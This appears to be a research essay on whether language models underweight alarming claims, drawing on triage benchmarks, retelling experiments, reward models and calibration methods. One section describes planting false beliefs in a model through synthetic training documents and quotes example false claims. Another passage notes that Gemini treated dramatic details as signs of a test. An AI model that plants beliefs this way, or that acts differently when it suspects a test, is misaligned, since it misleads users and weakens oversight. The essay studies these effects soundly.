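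The cases were unusually clear, because another model had written each one as a single message containing all the relevant facts. Patients usually reveal their symptoms bit by bit. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, imitated this by having 11 models respond after each new piece of information, and the models differed greatly. The signal-detection formulas introduced earlier separate how well each model distinguished urgent cases (d′) from how high it set the bar for calling a case urgent (c). These are the results for five of the models when they received only the patient's words:

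| | Urgent cases missed | Other cases called urgent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 5.9% | 26.6% | 2.19 | −0.47 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 15.7% | 18.3% | 1.91 | −0.05 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 19.6% | 10.1% | 2.13 | 0.21 |
| **Gemini Pro** | 45.1% | 2.8% | 2.03 | 0.89 |
| **HuatuoGPT-o1** | 86.3% | 1.8% | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Gemini Pro was about as good as GPT-5.5 at telling urgent cases from others, but it missed nearly three times as many because its threshold for calling a case urgent was much higher. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, also had a high threshold and was poor at telling the cases apart. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented could also raise the threshold. It increased the share of urgent cases that Gemini Flash Lite missed from 5.9% to 19.6% and cut its false urgent advice from 20.2% to 6.4%.

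The test had only 51 urgent items, so small differences between models mean little. Hua and colleagues also limited the length of answers, which may have cut off some recommendations, and GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and classified the answers. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 Mini and HuatuoGPT-o1.

Errors were more evenly split between under-triage and over-triage in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time and over-triaged 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and over-triaged 7.3%. In high-risk cases, under-triage rose to 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22% for Grok 4.1. Part of that rise is expected, because when the right answer is more urgent, more of the possible wrong answers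 are under-triage.

Triage tests only partly answer whether models rate bad outcomes as less likely than good ones. They measure whether a model recognises danger in the symptoms it is given, and they include no equally likely good outcomes for comparison. A model could over-triage because it overrates danger, or because it estimates the probability correctly but treats a missed emergency as very harmful.

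### Retelling bad news

A model can also make bad news sound better without doubting it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Gemini 3 Flash social media posts about leaving a job, starting another and moving to Seattle. The facts were the same in each post, but the emotion was anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. Each post went through a chain of 100 retellings, in which the model received the previous version and passed on the important parts to "the next AI agent". At the end, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. Another model then judged which of the five emotions best described it:

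| Original emotion | Still present after 100 retellings | Still present after rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| **Anxiety** | 96% | 27% |
| **Anger** | 94% | 59% |
| **Joy** | 89% | 92% |
| **Hope** | 32% | 24% |
| **Disgust** | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety persisted through a hundred retellings between AI agents, but mostly disappeared in a single rewrite for a person, where hope usually replaced it. The model evidently adapts the tone to its audience. If it softened a flood warning in the same way, readers might underestimate the danger even if the model had given the warning full credence.

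But a writer usually has more to be hopeful about with a new job than with a flood. The judging model also had to choose one of the five emotions, so it couldn't label a text neutral.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing threatening content. Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a controversial campus speaker into one text. After 100 retellings, 29% of the key ideas in an argument about violent confrontations survived, compared with 27% for an argument about free speech and 15% for one about the university's reputation. The model didn't selectively remove the threat, although these arguments also differ in many other ways.

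### Good news and bad news about the same scenario

In one OptimismBench test, two models did seem to give bad news less weight than good news. Cho and Koshiyama added a single favourable or unfavourable sentence to the scenarios and retested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. The favourable sentence raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, while the unfavourable one lowered them by only 7 to 10.

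However, the sentences may not have been equally strong evidence. In a scenario about a startup, the good news was that it had kept several customers for multiple contract cycles, and the bad news was that its expenses had been rising almost as quickly as its revenue. A healthy young company could also report such expenses, so a sensible forecaster might well react more to the good news.

Models may therefore give a claim slightly less credence just because it describes something bad, but none of these studies shows that they do. A large effect across all models is unlikely, because 15 chatbots overwhelmingly erred towards urgency when people described psychiatric symptoms.

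## What in training data and human feedback could cause the bias?

If language models give alarming claims too little credence, they must have learned to do so from their training text or in post-training. There are many possible causes at both stages, but evidence for them is hard to find. Most would also make a model doubt unexpected good news, so they would explain a bias against surprising claims in general rather than alarming ones in particular. A few would make a model expect too many disasters.

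### Rare sentences and rare events

A base model learns to predict text, so it produces common sentences more easily than rare ones, even when a task has only one right answer. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed this with five models and simple puzzles. GPT-4 decoded messages in a basic cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

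Sentences about a particular invasion are rarer than sentences about ordinary diplomacy, so the same habit might lead a model to write that talks are continuing when troops have already crossed the border. The puzzle results come from experiments, but extending them to belief is conjecture, because decoding a cipher tests whether a model can produce an unlikely sentence, not how much credence it gives to an unlikely claim. The habit would also make a model less likely to report an unexpected peace treaty, so it would not affect only alarming claims.

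McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input text influenced language models less than the probability of the output text. An event's improbability may therefore matter less when a model reads a news report about it in the conversation than when the model states that the event happened.

Training a model to reason at length weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 decoded 47% of the least likely messages and 92% of the most likely ones. o1 also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. Both GPT-4 and o1 are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the effect may be much smaller now.

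Models can also distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of phrases about commonplace activities, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or "a sigh". The probabilities that five models gave to these phrases clearly separated the probable, the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable, and they also predicted how likely people rated the events. This evidence is correlational and concerns everyday activities, not alarming events such as invasions. But it counts against the idea that a model cannot represent an event as unlikely yet possible.

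### What people bother to write down

How often something appears in text can be a very bad guide to how often it happens. Suppose that one of an airline's 100,000 flights crashes, and that journalists write 200 articles about the crash and 20 about flights that landed safely. Articles about the crash outnumber those about safe landings by ten to one. A model that estimated the risk of flying from this ratio would vastly overestimate it.

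Over-reporting of disasters in the news should therefore lead models to give disasters too much credence, the opposite of an alarm discount. The high forecasts for rare events in ForecastBench-Sim fit this prediction, but over-reporting doesn't explain why the same models tend to answer near 30%. Models are also trained on accident statistics, which can correct the impression the news gives. The effect of over-reporting on models' forecasts is still conjecture.

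Over-reporting could even make a model overestimate the risk of war in general while giving little credence to a report of a particular war. Its training text may be full of wars, which raises its estimate of the general risk. But nearly all the text about a given peaceful country describes that country at peace, and the model draws on that text when asked whether the country is now at war.

Training data also has thin coverage of the months before the knowledge cutoff. There will be little text about a war that began three weeks before the cutoff, while decades of text describe the peace. This would lower a model's credence in any recent change, whether it is a war or a new mayor. Thin coverage may be one reason Claude Sonnet 4's answers about the news got worse long before they collapsed. That pattern is a correlation, though, and it could also reflect changes in what developers collect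 from year to year.

### Planting facts in a model

Experimenters can test the effect of coverage directly by writing documents about an invented fact and training a model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims. For each claim, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, then had a language model turn the account into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

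They tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks and whether it kept to it when challenged. In a smaller model, they also used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true or false. The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

| Kind of false claim | Example | After training on the documents |
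|---|---|---|
| **Event after the cutoff** | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | The belief held up, and the probe couldn't tell any of these claims from true ones. |
| **Event before the cutoff** | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | The belief held up, and the probe missed three of the five claims. |
| **Subtle technical error** | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | The belief mostly held up, but the probe detected the claims. |
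| **Obvious falsehood** | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Some beliefs gave way under challenge, and the probe detected the claims. |

The best predictor of success was the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor, so asking a model about its doubts may not be enough to measure them.

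The model also needed enough documents, usually between 2,000 and 10,000, before it began to accept a claim, and additional documents helped the least plausible claims most. A shocking event just before the cutoff therefore starts with a low probability and has little coverage to raise it. The same would apply equally to a surprise peace agreement that week.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single account, the model answered direct questions about as well but was much less likely to use the claim when reasoning about related subjects. Newspapers often reprint the same agency report, so if this finding carries over to real news, a model trained on many versions of one report about a bank failure could confirm the failure when asked but ignore it when assessing the bank's partners.

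One control result resembles the denials that users have published. Slocum and colleagues took surprising real news from after the cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted a version in which it hadn't happened. Even before they planted anything, Llama tended to side with the false version when it gave an answer, although it declined to answer half of the open-ended questions. They explain that they had picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the versions in which the events hadn't happened seemed more likely in advance. Llama's preference for those versions could therefore have been entirely reasonable.

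The experiment shows that a claim's plausibility affects what a model learns, but it doesn't show whether being alarming also matters. A tester could find out by adding pairs of claims to the training documents, one alarming and one calm, to which the model initially assigns equal probability. If the model needed more documents to learn the alarming claims, the bias against them would be forming during training itself. Using fictional towns and companies would prevent the resulting model from spreading rumours about real ones.

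### Learned facts against reports just read

A report that a model finds through search is only text in the conversation, much like an instruction from the developer and unlike a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues compared planting facts in a model with giving them in instructions. For each false claim, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and used the most effective set.

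In ordinary tasks, models usually acted on a claim whether they had learned it from documents or from instructions, unless it was obviously false. One such task was to write code for a smart oven after learning that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. But when the experimenters told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns, the model that had only read instructions often abandoned the claim. The model trained on documents usually kept to it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

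Longer reasoning didn't change the trained beliefs either. Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before answering, sometimes stated that 350°F was the usual advice but still answered 450°F.

This difference could help explain why an out-of-date model is so hard to correct. It learned about the world before the cutoff in training, while the news that contradicts what it learned is only in the conversation. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the model may drop the news more readily than what it learned in training. Such a bias would favour whatever was true before the cutoff, however alarming. If a war ended after the cutoff, the model might keep saying that it was still going on.

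However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to reports a model has just read. The planted claims were false, so a model was right to give them up when challenged. A real search result also comes with sources the model can check, whereas the instructions only asserted the claim. And a model may do more than repeat a claim it reads. A standard probe, trained on general true and false statements, mostly classified the claims as true whether the model had learned them from documents or from instructions. But a stricter probe, designed to find any consistent difference, could distinguish the claims given in instructions from true statements.

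FutureBench fits the same account, since models resisted false passages better when training had left them something to set against the text.

### Does alarming writing look false?

Phrases like "catastrophe" and "they don't want you to know" appear in hoaxes, thrillers and predictions of doom that did not come true. A model could learn from such text that an alarming style is a sign of falsehood. Unlike most of the causes so far, this one would specifically lower a model's credence in alarming claims.

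It can be reasonable to use style as evidence. If breathlessly written posts are false more often than sober ones, a reader should trust them less. But it would be a mistake to apply the same doubt to a plainly written agency report because its subject resembles a thriller plot.

Models may be less sensitive to signs of reliability than this explanation requires, at least during training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. None of these changes strongly affected what the model came to believe. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the change in style may not have caused the drop.

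The stricter probe offers weak evidence for the opposite. Slocum and colleagues found that it responded to signs of whether a statement was hypothetical and how normal it was. The planted documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and they suspect that the probe relied on this difference. The link between surprised wording and false claims was therefore a feature of their documents. The researchers caution that the probe's success doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims.

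A fiction label may work better than a plain denial at keeping a model from believing false claims in its training data. In an informal experiment inspired by the paper *Negation Neglect*, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, trained a model on false documents with different introductions. The statement "The document below is false" did little to reduce the model's belief in the claims. Its belief was significantly lower when the introduction named a known fiction author or reported that a credible expert had called the claims false. gabeorosan suggests that these introductions look more like text from the model's original training.

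If so, a model could discount a true report that resembles fiction closely enough. Gemini did something similar when its reasoning described real news as satire. But the experiment used explicit labels, and it tested training documents, not reports that a model reads in a conversation.

Models' neglect of plain denials also suggests that they would give alarming claims too much credence. Fact-checkers publish many articles that repeat a frightening rumour in order to deny it, and a model trained on these articles might learn the rumour but not the denial. However, fact-checkers often quote experts, so many of their articles contain the kind of denial that worked.

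### What raters reward

Human feedback could add a preference for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe the reward that an answer earns as

reward = usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

If α is zero, raters care only about how useful an answer is, while a positive α means they also favour answers typical of the base model's output. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings, with each pair answering the same request and rated equally correct. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

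Training on such ratings exaggerates the preferences of the base model. Among answers that are equally useful,

probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Here β is how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. Suppose a base model continues a news story with "the crisis eased" 80% of the time and "the crisis deepened" 20% of the time, and raters find both equally useful. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, so the shares after training are in the ratio 0.8² to 0.2², and the second ending falls from 20% to about 6%.

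This could easily happen with claims about the future or this morning's news, because raters often can't check them. But the bias favours whatever is typical under the base model. If stories about a certain volcano usually end in an eruption, the bias will make eruptions more common in the model's answers.

A change in what a model writes may also not affect the probabilities it states. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, the models kept giving the same few answers, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with their probabilities, the average probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. These frequencies aren't probabilities of real events, but the result shows that a model that repeats a few answers hasn't necessarily lost what it learned about the others.

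Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict. It finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. So if these judges favour familiar accounts of the world, post-training is unlikely to be the main reason.

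### Do reward models punish grim answers?

Most human feedback reaches a language model through a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers raters will prefer. If raters disliked alarming answers, a reward model should score those answers lower. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available reward models. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 words and fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated the test with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever".

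The reward models scored positive words higher when the question was about the greatest thing, and negative words higher when it was about the worst thing. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that reward models penalise grim words whatever the question. However, the result may not carry over to forecasts of an epidemic, which are very different from one-word opinions.

Other results are consistent with a subtler penalty. In nine of the ten reward models, a word's score as the best thing rose more steeply with its positivity among positive words than among negative ones. Scores for the worst thing changed more steeply among negative words than among positive ones in only five of the ten. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which answer is better, instead of which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

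Reward models can also penalize a word because of where it appeared in training. Several words for minority groups received very low scores, even though the question had nothing to do with them. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words are overrepresented in the unsafe answers that raters reject. Words such as "massacre" and "outbreak" might acquire a similar penalty if they often appear in rejected answers. This is conjecture, and the results from asking for the worst thing suggest that the question can override such a penalty.

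Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, two of the ten reward models showed this pattern on the question about the best thing, and eight showed it on the question about the worst thing. A preference for the familiar may be most noticeable when the right answer is something bad. Some noncommittal answers, such as "depends", also scored well on both questions. Rewarding such answers would encourage a model to say that it can't tell, which is much better than a flat denial.

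More direct evidence would come from ratings of correct answers that differ in how alarming they are. The data that Zhang and colleagues used already include ratings for correctness, so a tester could have people rate each answer for alarm and add a term to the formula:

reward = usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + δ × alarm + noise

A negative δ would mean that raters penalise alarming answers that are just as correct and typical as less alarming ones. But they might be reacting to tone, since a correct answer can be needlessly frightening. To separate the two, the tester would also need pairs of answers that describe the same danger in the same tone and differ only in the probability they give it.

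### Written rules

Developers train their models to follow published rules of behavior, so a rule that favored reassurance could create a bias. OpenAI's current rules do not appear to call for false certainty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the company's October 2026 Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that followed this rule would have said it didn't know whether Maduro had been captured if it couldn't search and its training data ended long before the raid on Caracas.

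The rule was probably not very different when ChatGPT denied the capture in January. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The denial therefore looks like a failure to follow the guidance rather than a result of it.

A model trained on good rules may still learn too little about hard cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A user's unconfirmed report of an invasion is difficult because a model can be wrong to accept it or to deny it.

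A company's own interests could also affect what it rewards. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A chatbot that announced an imaginary war would cause such harm, but a chatbot that denied a real raid also caused it, so it is unclear which way this goal would push a model. Testing the effect of any rule would require training two copies of the same model, one with the rule and one without it.

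### Lessons learned too broadly

Post-training could also cause the bias by accident, if a model applies a useful lesson in the wrong place. The explanations below are conjectures about how this could happen:

| What training rewards | What the model might wrongly learn | Claims it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| **A calm tone** | Describe dangers as less serious than they are. | Alarming claims, though perhaps only in how the model words them |
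| **Not spreading misinformation** | Treat unconfirmed news as false. | Early reports, especially shocking ones |
| **Relying on official bodies** | Wait for an official statement before believing anything. | Disasters that officials are slow to admit, but not official false alarms |
| **Not inventing facts** | Deny whatever it can't recall. | All news after the cutoff |
| **Ignoring commands hidden in web pages** | Distrust everything that a search returns. | All retrieved news |
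| **Good behavior in invented emergencies** | Treat dramatic events as fiction. | Alarming claims |

Some of these explanations have a little indirect support. Gemini 3 Flash softens anxious posts for human readers, which would make sense if training rewarded a calm tone. In its reasoning, Gemini has also treated dramatic details as signs of a test. Neither observation shows that post-training was the cause.

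Penalties for invented facts explain denial less convincingly, because they should teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, as the fine-tuned models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* mostly did. A model might deny an event instead if its training included many questions with false premises but few with true premises that it couldn't recall. It would then learn that an unfamiliar premise is usually false.

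A model that relied on official bodies would also give too little credence to accurate early warnings from other sources. For example, a local doctor may report an unusual illness weeks before a health ministry confirms an outbreak. A test that used only official warnings would not detect this error. The same model might also give too much credence to a false alarm from the ministry.

The effect of post-training is likely to vary between developers. Cho and Koshiyama found that it moved Qwen and Llama models' probabilities in opposite directions, and in the Llama comparison by Merrill and colleagues, it pushed epidemic forecasts far too high. Post-training also doesn't always narrow a model's answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on example answers can make a model's output either less or more varied than the examples, depending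 on the model and the data.

Developers could find out which training stage causes any bias by saving a copy of the model after each stage and testing every copy on the same matched pairs of alarming and calm claims. For example, if the model began giving less credence to the alarming claims only after it was trained to resist hidden commands, that training would be the likely cause. Outsiders can rarely run this test because most companies don't release the intermediate copies.

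## What corrects the bias, and what does each correction cost?

No experiment has isolated a bias against believing alarming claims, so anyone who corrects for one may be adjusting a model that doesn't have it. A good correction should therefore do little harm when the bias is absent. The simplest corrections change only what the model reads before it answers.

### The date, a search and a rule against denial

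Many of the denials users published came from models that seemed to treat the end of their training text as the present. An obvious remedy is to state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested this by telling models that the current year was one of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, a small model that had seen such statements in post-training gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training.

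The researchers also had models continue phrases such as "In 2015 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 2015 as past, and one that continues with "will" treats it as future. The year at which the tense changes is the one the model implicitly treats as the present. For the small model, stating the date moved that year to the target only 1.7% of the time. Other models varied widely:

| Model | Right year when asked | Right year implied by verb tense |
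|---|---|---|
| **OLMo2-1B, trained with dates** | 95% | 2% |
| **Gemma3-27B** | 30% | 26% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 100% | 1% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 100% | 53% |

This split may help explain how Gemini 3 could have the correct date in its instructions and still reason that the date was in the future. But most of the target years were decades from the end of the training text, and a chatbot usually needs to move forward by only a year or two. When the target was 2029, about five years after OLMo2-1B's training text ended, the model's verb tense did change at the right year.

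Adding the date has almost no drawbacks, though a model that relies on it will also accept a wrong one. The model still won't know what has happened since its cutoff, and finding out usually takes a search. According to PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates*, the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed from having the model mention its cutoff when users asked about current news to having it search automatically. The model eventually did search when WIRED asked it about Maduro. Searching takes time and money, and it exposes the model to false pages, which models in FutureBench usually believed when the news was recent.

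When a chatbot can't search, its instructions can tell it not to deny what it can't check. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the model's 9 November instructions, which give the current date, put its reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026, and say that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same rule and a cutoff one month later.

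This rule suits weak evidence, such as an anonymous post. If a careful outlet has reported the event, answering "I can't tell" ignores most of that evidence. But a model without search often can't tell whether a user has quoted the outlet accurately.

An older version of the rule was riskier. PromptLayer reports that instructions from late 2024 forbade Claude to call events "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". A model that followed this literally couldn't reassure someone frightened by a hoax.

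Developers can also name a particular event that the model must not deny. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks because of US export controls. The Opus 5 instructions describe the suspension and tell Claude to confirm it if asked. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 instructions stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed the statement for Opus 4.7, whose training text was recent enough to make it unnecessary. Somebody has to write each notice, so this method can't help with an invasion that began an hour ago.

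These rules also don't cover every user. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with search turned off, and that updates don't apply to developers who connect their own software to Claude. Those developers have to supply the date and the rule themselves. Anthropic published the wording without figures on how many denials it prevents.

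### Warnings and multiple estimates

Another easy correction is to warn the model about its bias. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often show optimism bias and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they describe as removing about a third of its +10.0 Skew.

A lower average doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less optimistic, because the warning could have reduced Skew by lowering the model's probabilities for bad outcomes too. If GPT-5.4 had cut its estimate for a failed product from 56% to 52%, its Skew would have improved even though it gave the harm less credence. To find out whether a warning works, a tester would have to report results for good and bad outcomes separately.

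The same warning could also make a model with a different bias less accurate. In the simulated cities, every model already gave rare events too high a probability on average, and a warning not to underrate disasters might push those forecasts even higher.

An outside estimate, such as the base rates stated in some OptimismBench scenarios, gives the model more information than a general warning. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that including the current prediction-market price substantially improved forecasts on questions that had one. Adding historical base rates to the other questions made almost no difference, because the system could already find better data by searching. The drawback of using market prices is that the model inherits the market's mistakes. If traders are ignoring a warning, the model is more likely to ignore it too.

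Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them has inconsistent effects. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates. One item described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked once. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

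Jhang's most relevant test measured whether models believe what they have just read. Jhang told them how an everyday situation had turned out and then asked for the probability of that outcome, so the ideal answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. The gpt-oss-120b result was the only one of 45 preregistered tests to show an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful.

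Part of the problem may be that when the right answer is close to 100%, a model's estimates have more room to be too low than too high, so the average of five different estimates tends to fall. Near 0%, the same spread would raise the average. Asking for multiple estimates could therefore make a model give too little credence to a confirmed disaster and too much to a rare one. Sonnet's improvement shows that this doesn't always happen.

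Asking for weights can also change the answers. In a follow-up experiment, it increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 points, while using the weights to calculate the average changed those measures by less than 0.1 point.

In a small pilot test, the order of the answers also mattered. GPT-4o-mini's average error on four probability problems was 10.9 points with a single answer and 19.3 with five unordered estimates. The error fell to 7.3 when the model gave its best estimate first and then five in rising order, and to 6.4 when the prompt focused it on how the evidence should change the prior. This is weak evidence, since the test used only four problems and an old model, but prompting a model to work through the steps of Bayes' rule looks more promising than asking for more numbers.

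### Rescaling the probabilities

A developer can also leave the model alone and adjust the probability it gives. The usual formula, known as Platt scaling, is

logit p′ = a + b × logit p, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's probability and p′ is the corrected one. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds:

new odds = eᵃ × (old odds)ᵇ

Increasing a raises every probability. If b is above 1, probabilities move away from 50%, which forecasters call sharpening or extremizing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that a common way of sharpening the average of several forecasts is a special case of this formula in which a is zero.

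The two adjustments affect alarming claims very differently:

| Model's credence | Sharpened (a = 0, b = 1.5) | Raised (a = 0.7, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.1% | 2% |
| **20%** | 11% | 33% |
| **50%** | 50% | 67% |
| **80%** | 89% | 89% |

Sharpening can improve a model whose forecasts are too close to 50% on most questions. But if the model underestimates the probability of a disaster, sharpening makes the error worse, lowering a forecast of 20% to 11%, or one of 1% to about 0.1%. Sharpening helps if the model overestimates the probability of rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1.5% and the model forecasts 7%, sharpening would lower the forecast to 2%.

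Even on ordinary questions, a fixed amount of sharpening can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried b = √3 (about 1.73), and the average Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for events and their opposites also became less consistent, with the squared error rising by 61%. PaLM 2's average answers of 25% and 60% illustrate why. They add up to 85% instead of 100%, and sharpening them with the same b gives 13% and 67%, which lowers the total to 80%.

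Raising credence only for alarming claims addresses an alarm discount directly. With a = 0.7, the odds roughly double, and 20% becomes 33%. But the formula raises true and false claims alike, so a false alarm at 20% also rises to 33%. The model still ranks the alarming claims in the same order, so it gets no better at telling the true ones from the false ones.

The change corrects the model if a third of the claims it rates 20% likely turn out to be true. If only a fifth do, the model's estimates were already accurate, and the change introduces an error as large as the one it was meant to remove.

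The values of a and b have to come from questions with known answers, including warnings of events that didn't happen, or the forecaster's dilemma will return.

Murphy tested a version with a separate adjustment for each source of questions, which is similar to having one for alarming claims and another for calm ones. The separate adjustments made no clear difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, they raised the score by 1 to 2 points on a 100-point scale. A correction that helps one model may do nothing for another, and a developer would have to refit it after every update.

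Murphy's system also raises any forecast below 2% to 2% and lowers any above 98% to 98% before submitting it. This protects its score from an occasional overconfident mistake and prevents an alarm discount from pushing a submitted forecast below 2%. But it overstates a 1-in-10,000 risk by a factor of 200, which could cause many false alarms if a decision depends on probabilities that small.

### Training on real outcomes

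Training can change the forecasts themselves. A developer asks the model questions about the future, waits for the outcomes, and rewards its forecasts using a proper scoring rule. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system whose reward is the negative Brier score, so the model does best by giving the probability its information supports. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the idea to agents that forecast the same question on several dates, and proves that an added reward for correctly formatted answers needn't change the best forecast. Training on successive dates might also teach a model how much to revise its forecast after bad news, which the models in the FreeCiv game judged badly.

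Rewarding a model only for right answers could make the bias worse. Suppose 100 banks each have a 5% chance of failing, and a model earns a point for every correct yes-or-no prediction. It does best by answering "no" every time, which earns about 95 points and misses all the failures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that such rewards don't distinguish confident errors from cautious guesses, so they can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. Adding a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward counteracts this.

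Training on outcomes improves forecasts in general. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that it improved accuracy and calibration, including on independently written Metaculus questions, and that the trained model forecast better than a much larger model of the same generation. FutureWorld's agents improved over eight days of training on live questions.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scores on 965 questions that the models hadn't trained on. Every trained version had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the original model. Training with the logarithmic score produced the lowest calibration error, and training with the Brier score produced the best Brier score.

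These are averages, so a model could achieve them without getting better at estimating the probability of rare disasters. A reward based on the logarithmic score gives a model more incentive to stop underestimating that probability than one based on the Brier score, which gives it little.

Beta(2, 8), one of the other scores, belongs to a family that can emphasise a chosen range of probabilities. Under the usual definition, it emphasises those around 20%. Unlike counting each disaster more heavily, it doesn't reward exaggeration.

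The most relevant result is in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). The researchers trained a model to forecast supply chain disruptions, which are infrequent but costly, and it substantially outperformed GPT-5 on accuracy, calibration and precision. This suggests that training can improve forecasts of rare harm in a narrow field. However, higher precision means that a larger share of the model's warnings came true, which a model can achieve by giving fewer warnings. GPT-5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, and the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company.

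An earlier model from the same company, Foresight-32B, did less well in Murphy's comparison. On questions from November 2025, it scored 69.3 out of 100, while a simple baseline made from market prices and historical rates scored 70.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Murphy's own system scored 74.9 using Gemini 3.1 Pro without further training. So a better general model and good search can matter more than training on outcomes.

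Rare disasters are hard to learn from because each outcome provides little information. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the noise in outcomes and the scarcity of similar past events as central difficulties. Measuring a 1% risk to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent cases, and there have been far fewer comparable pandemics or banking crises than that.

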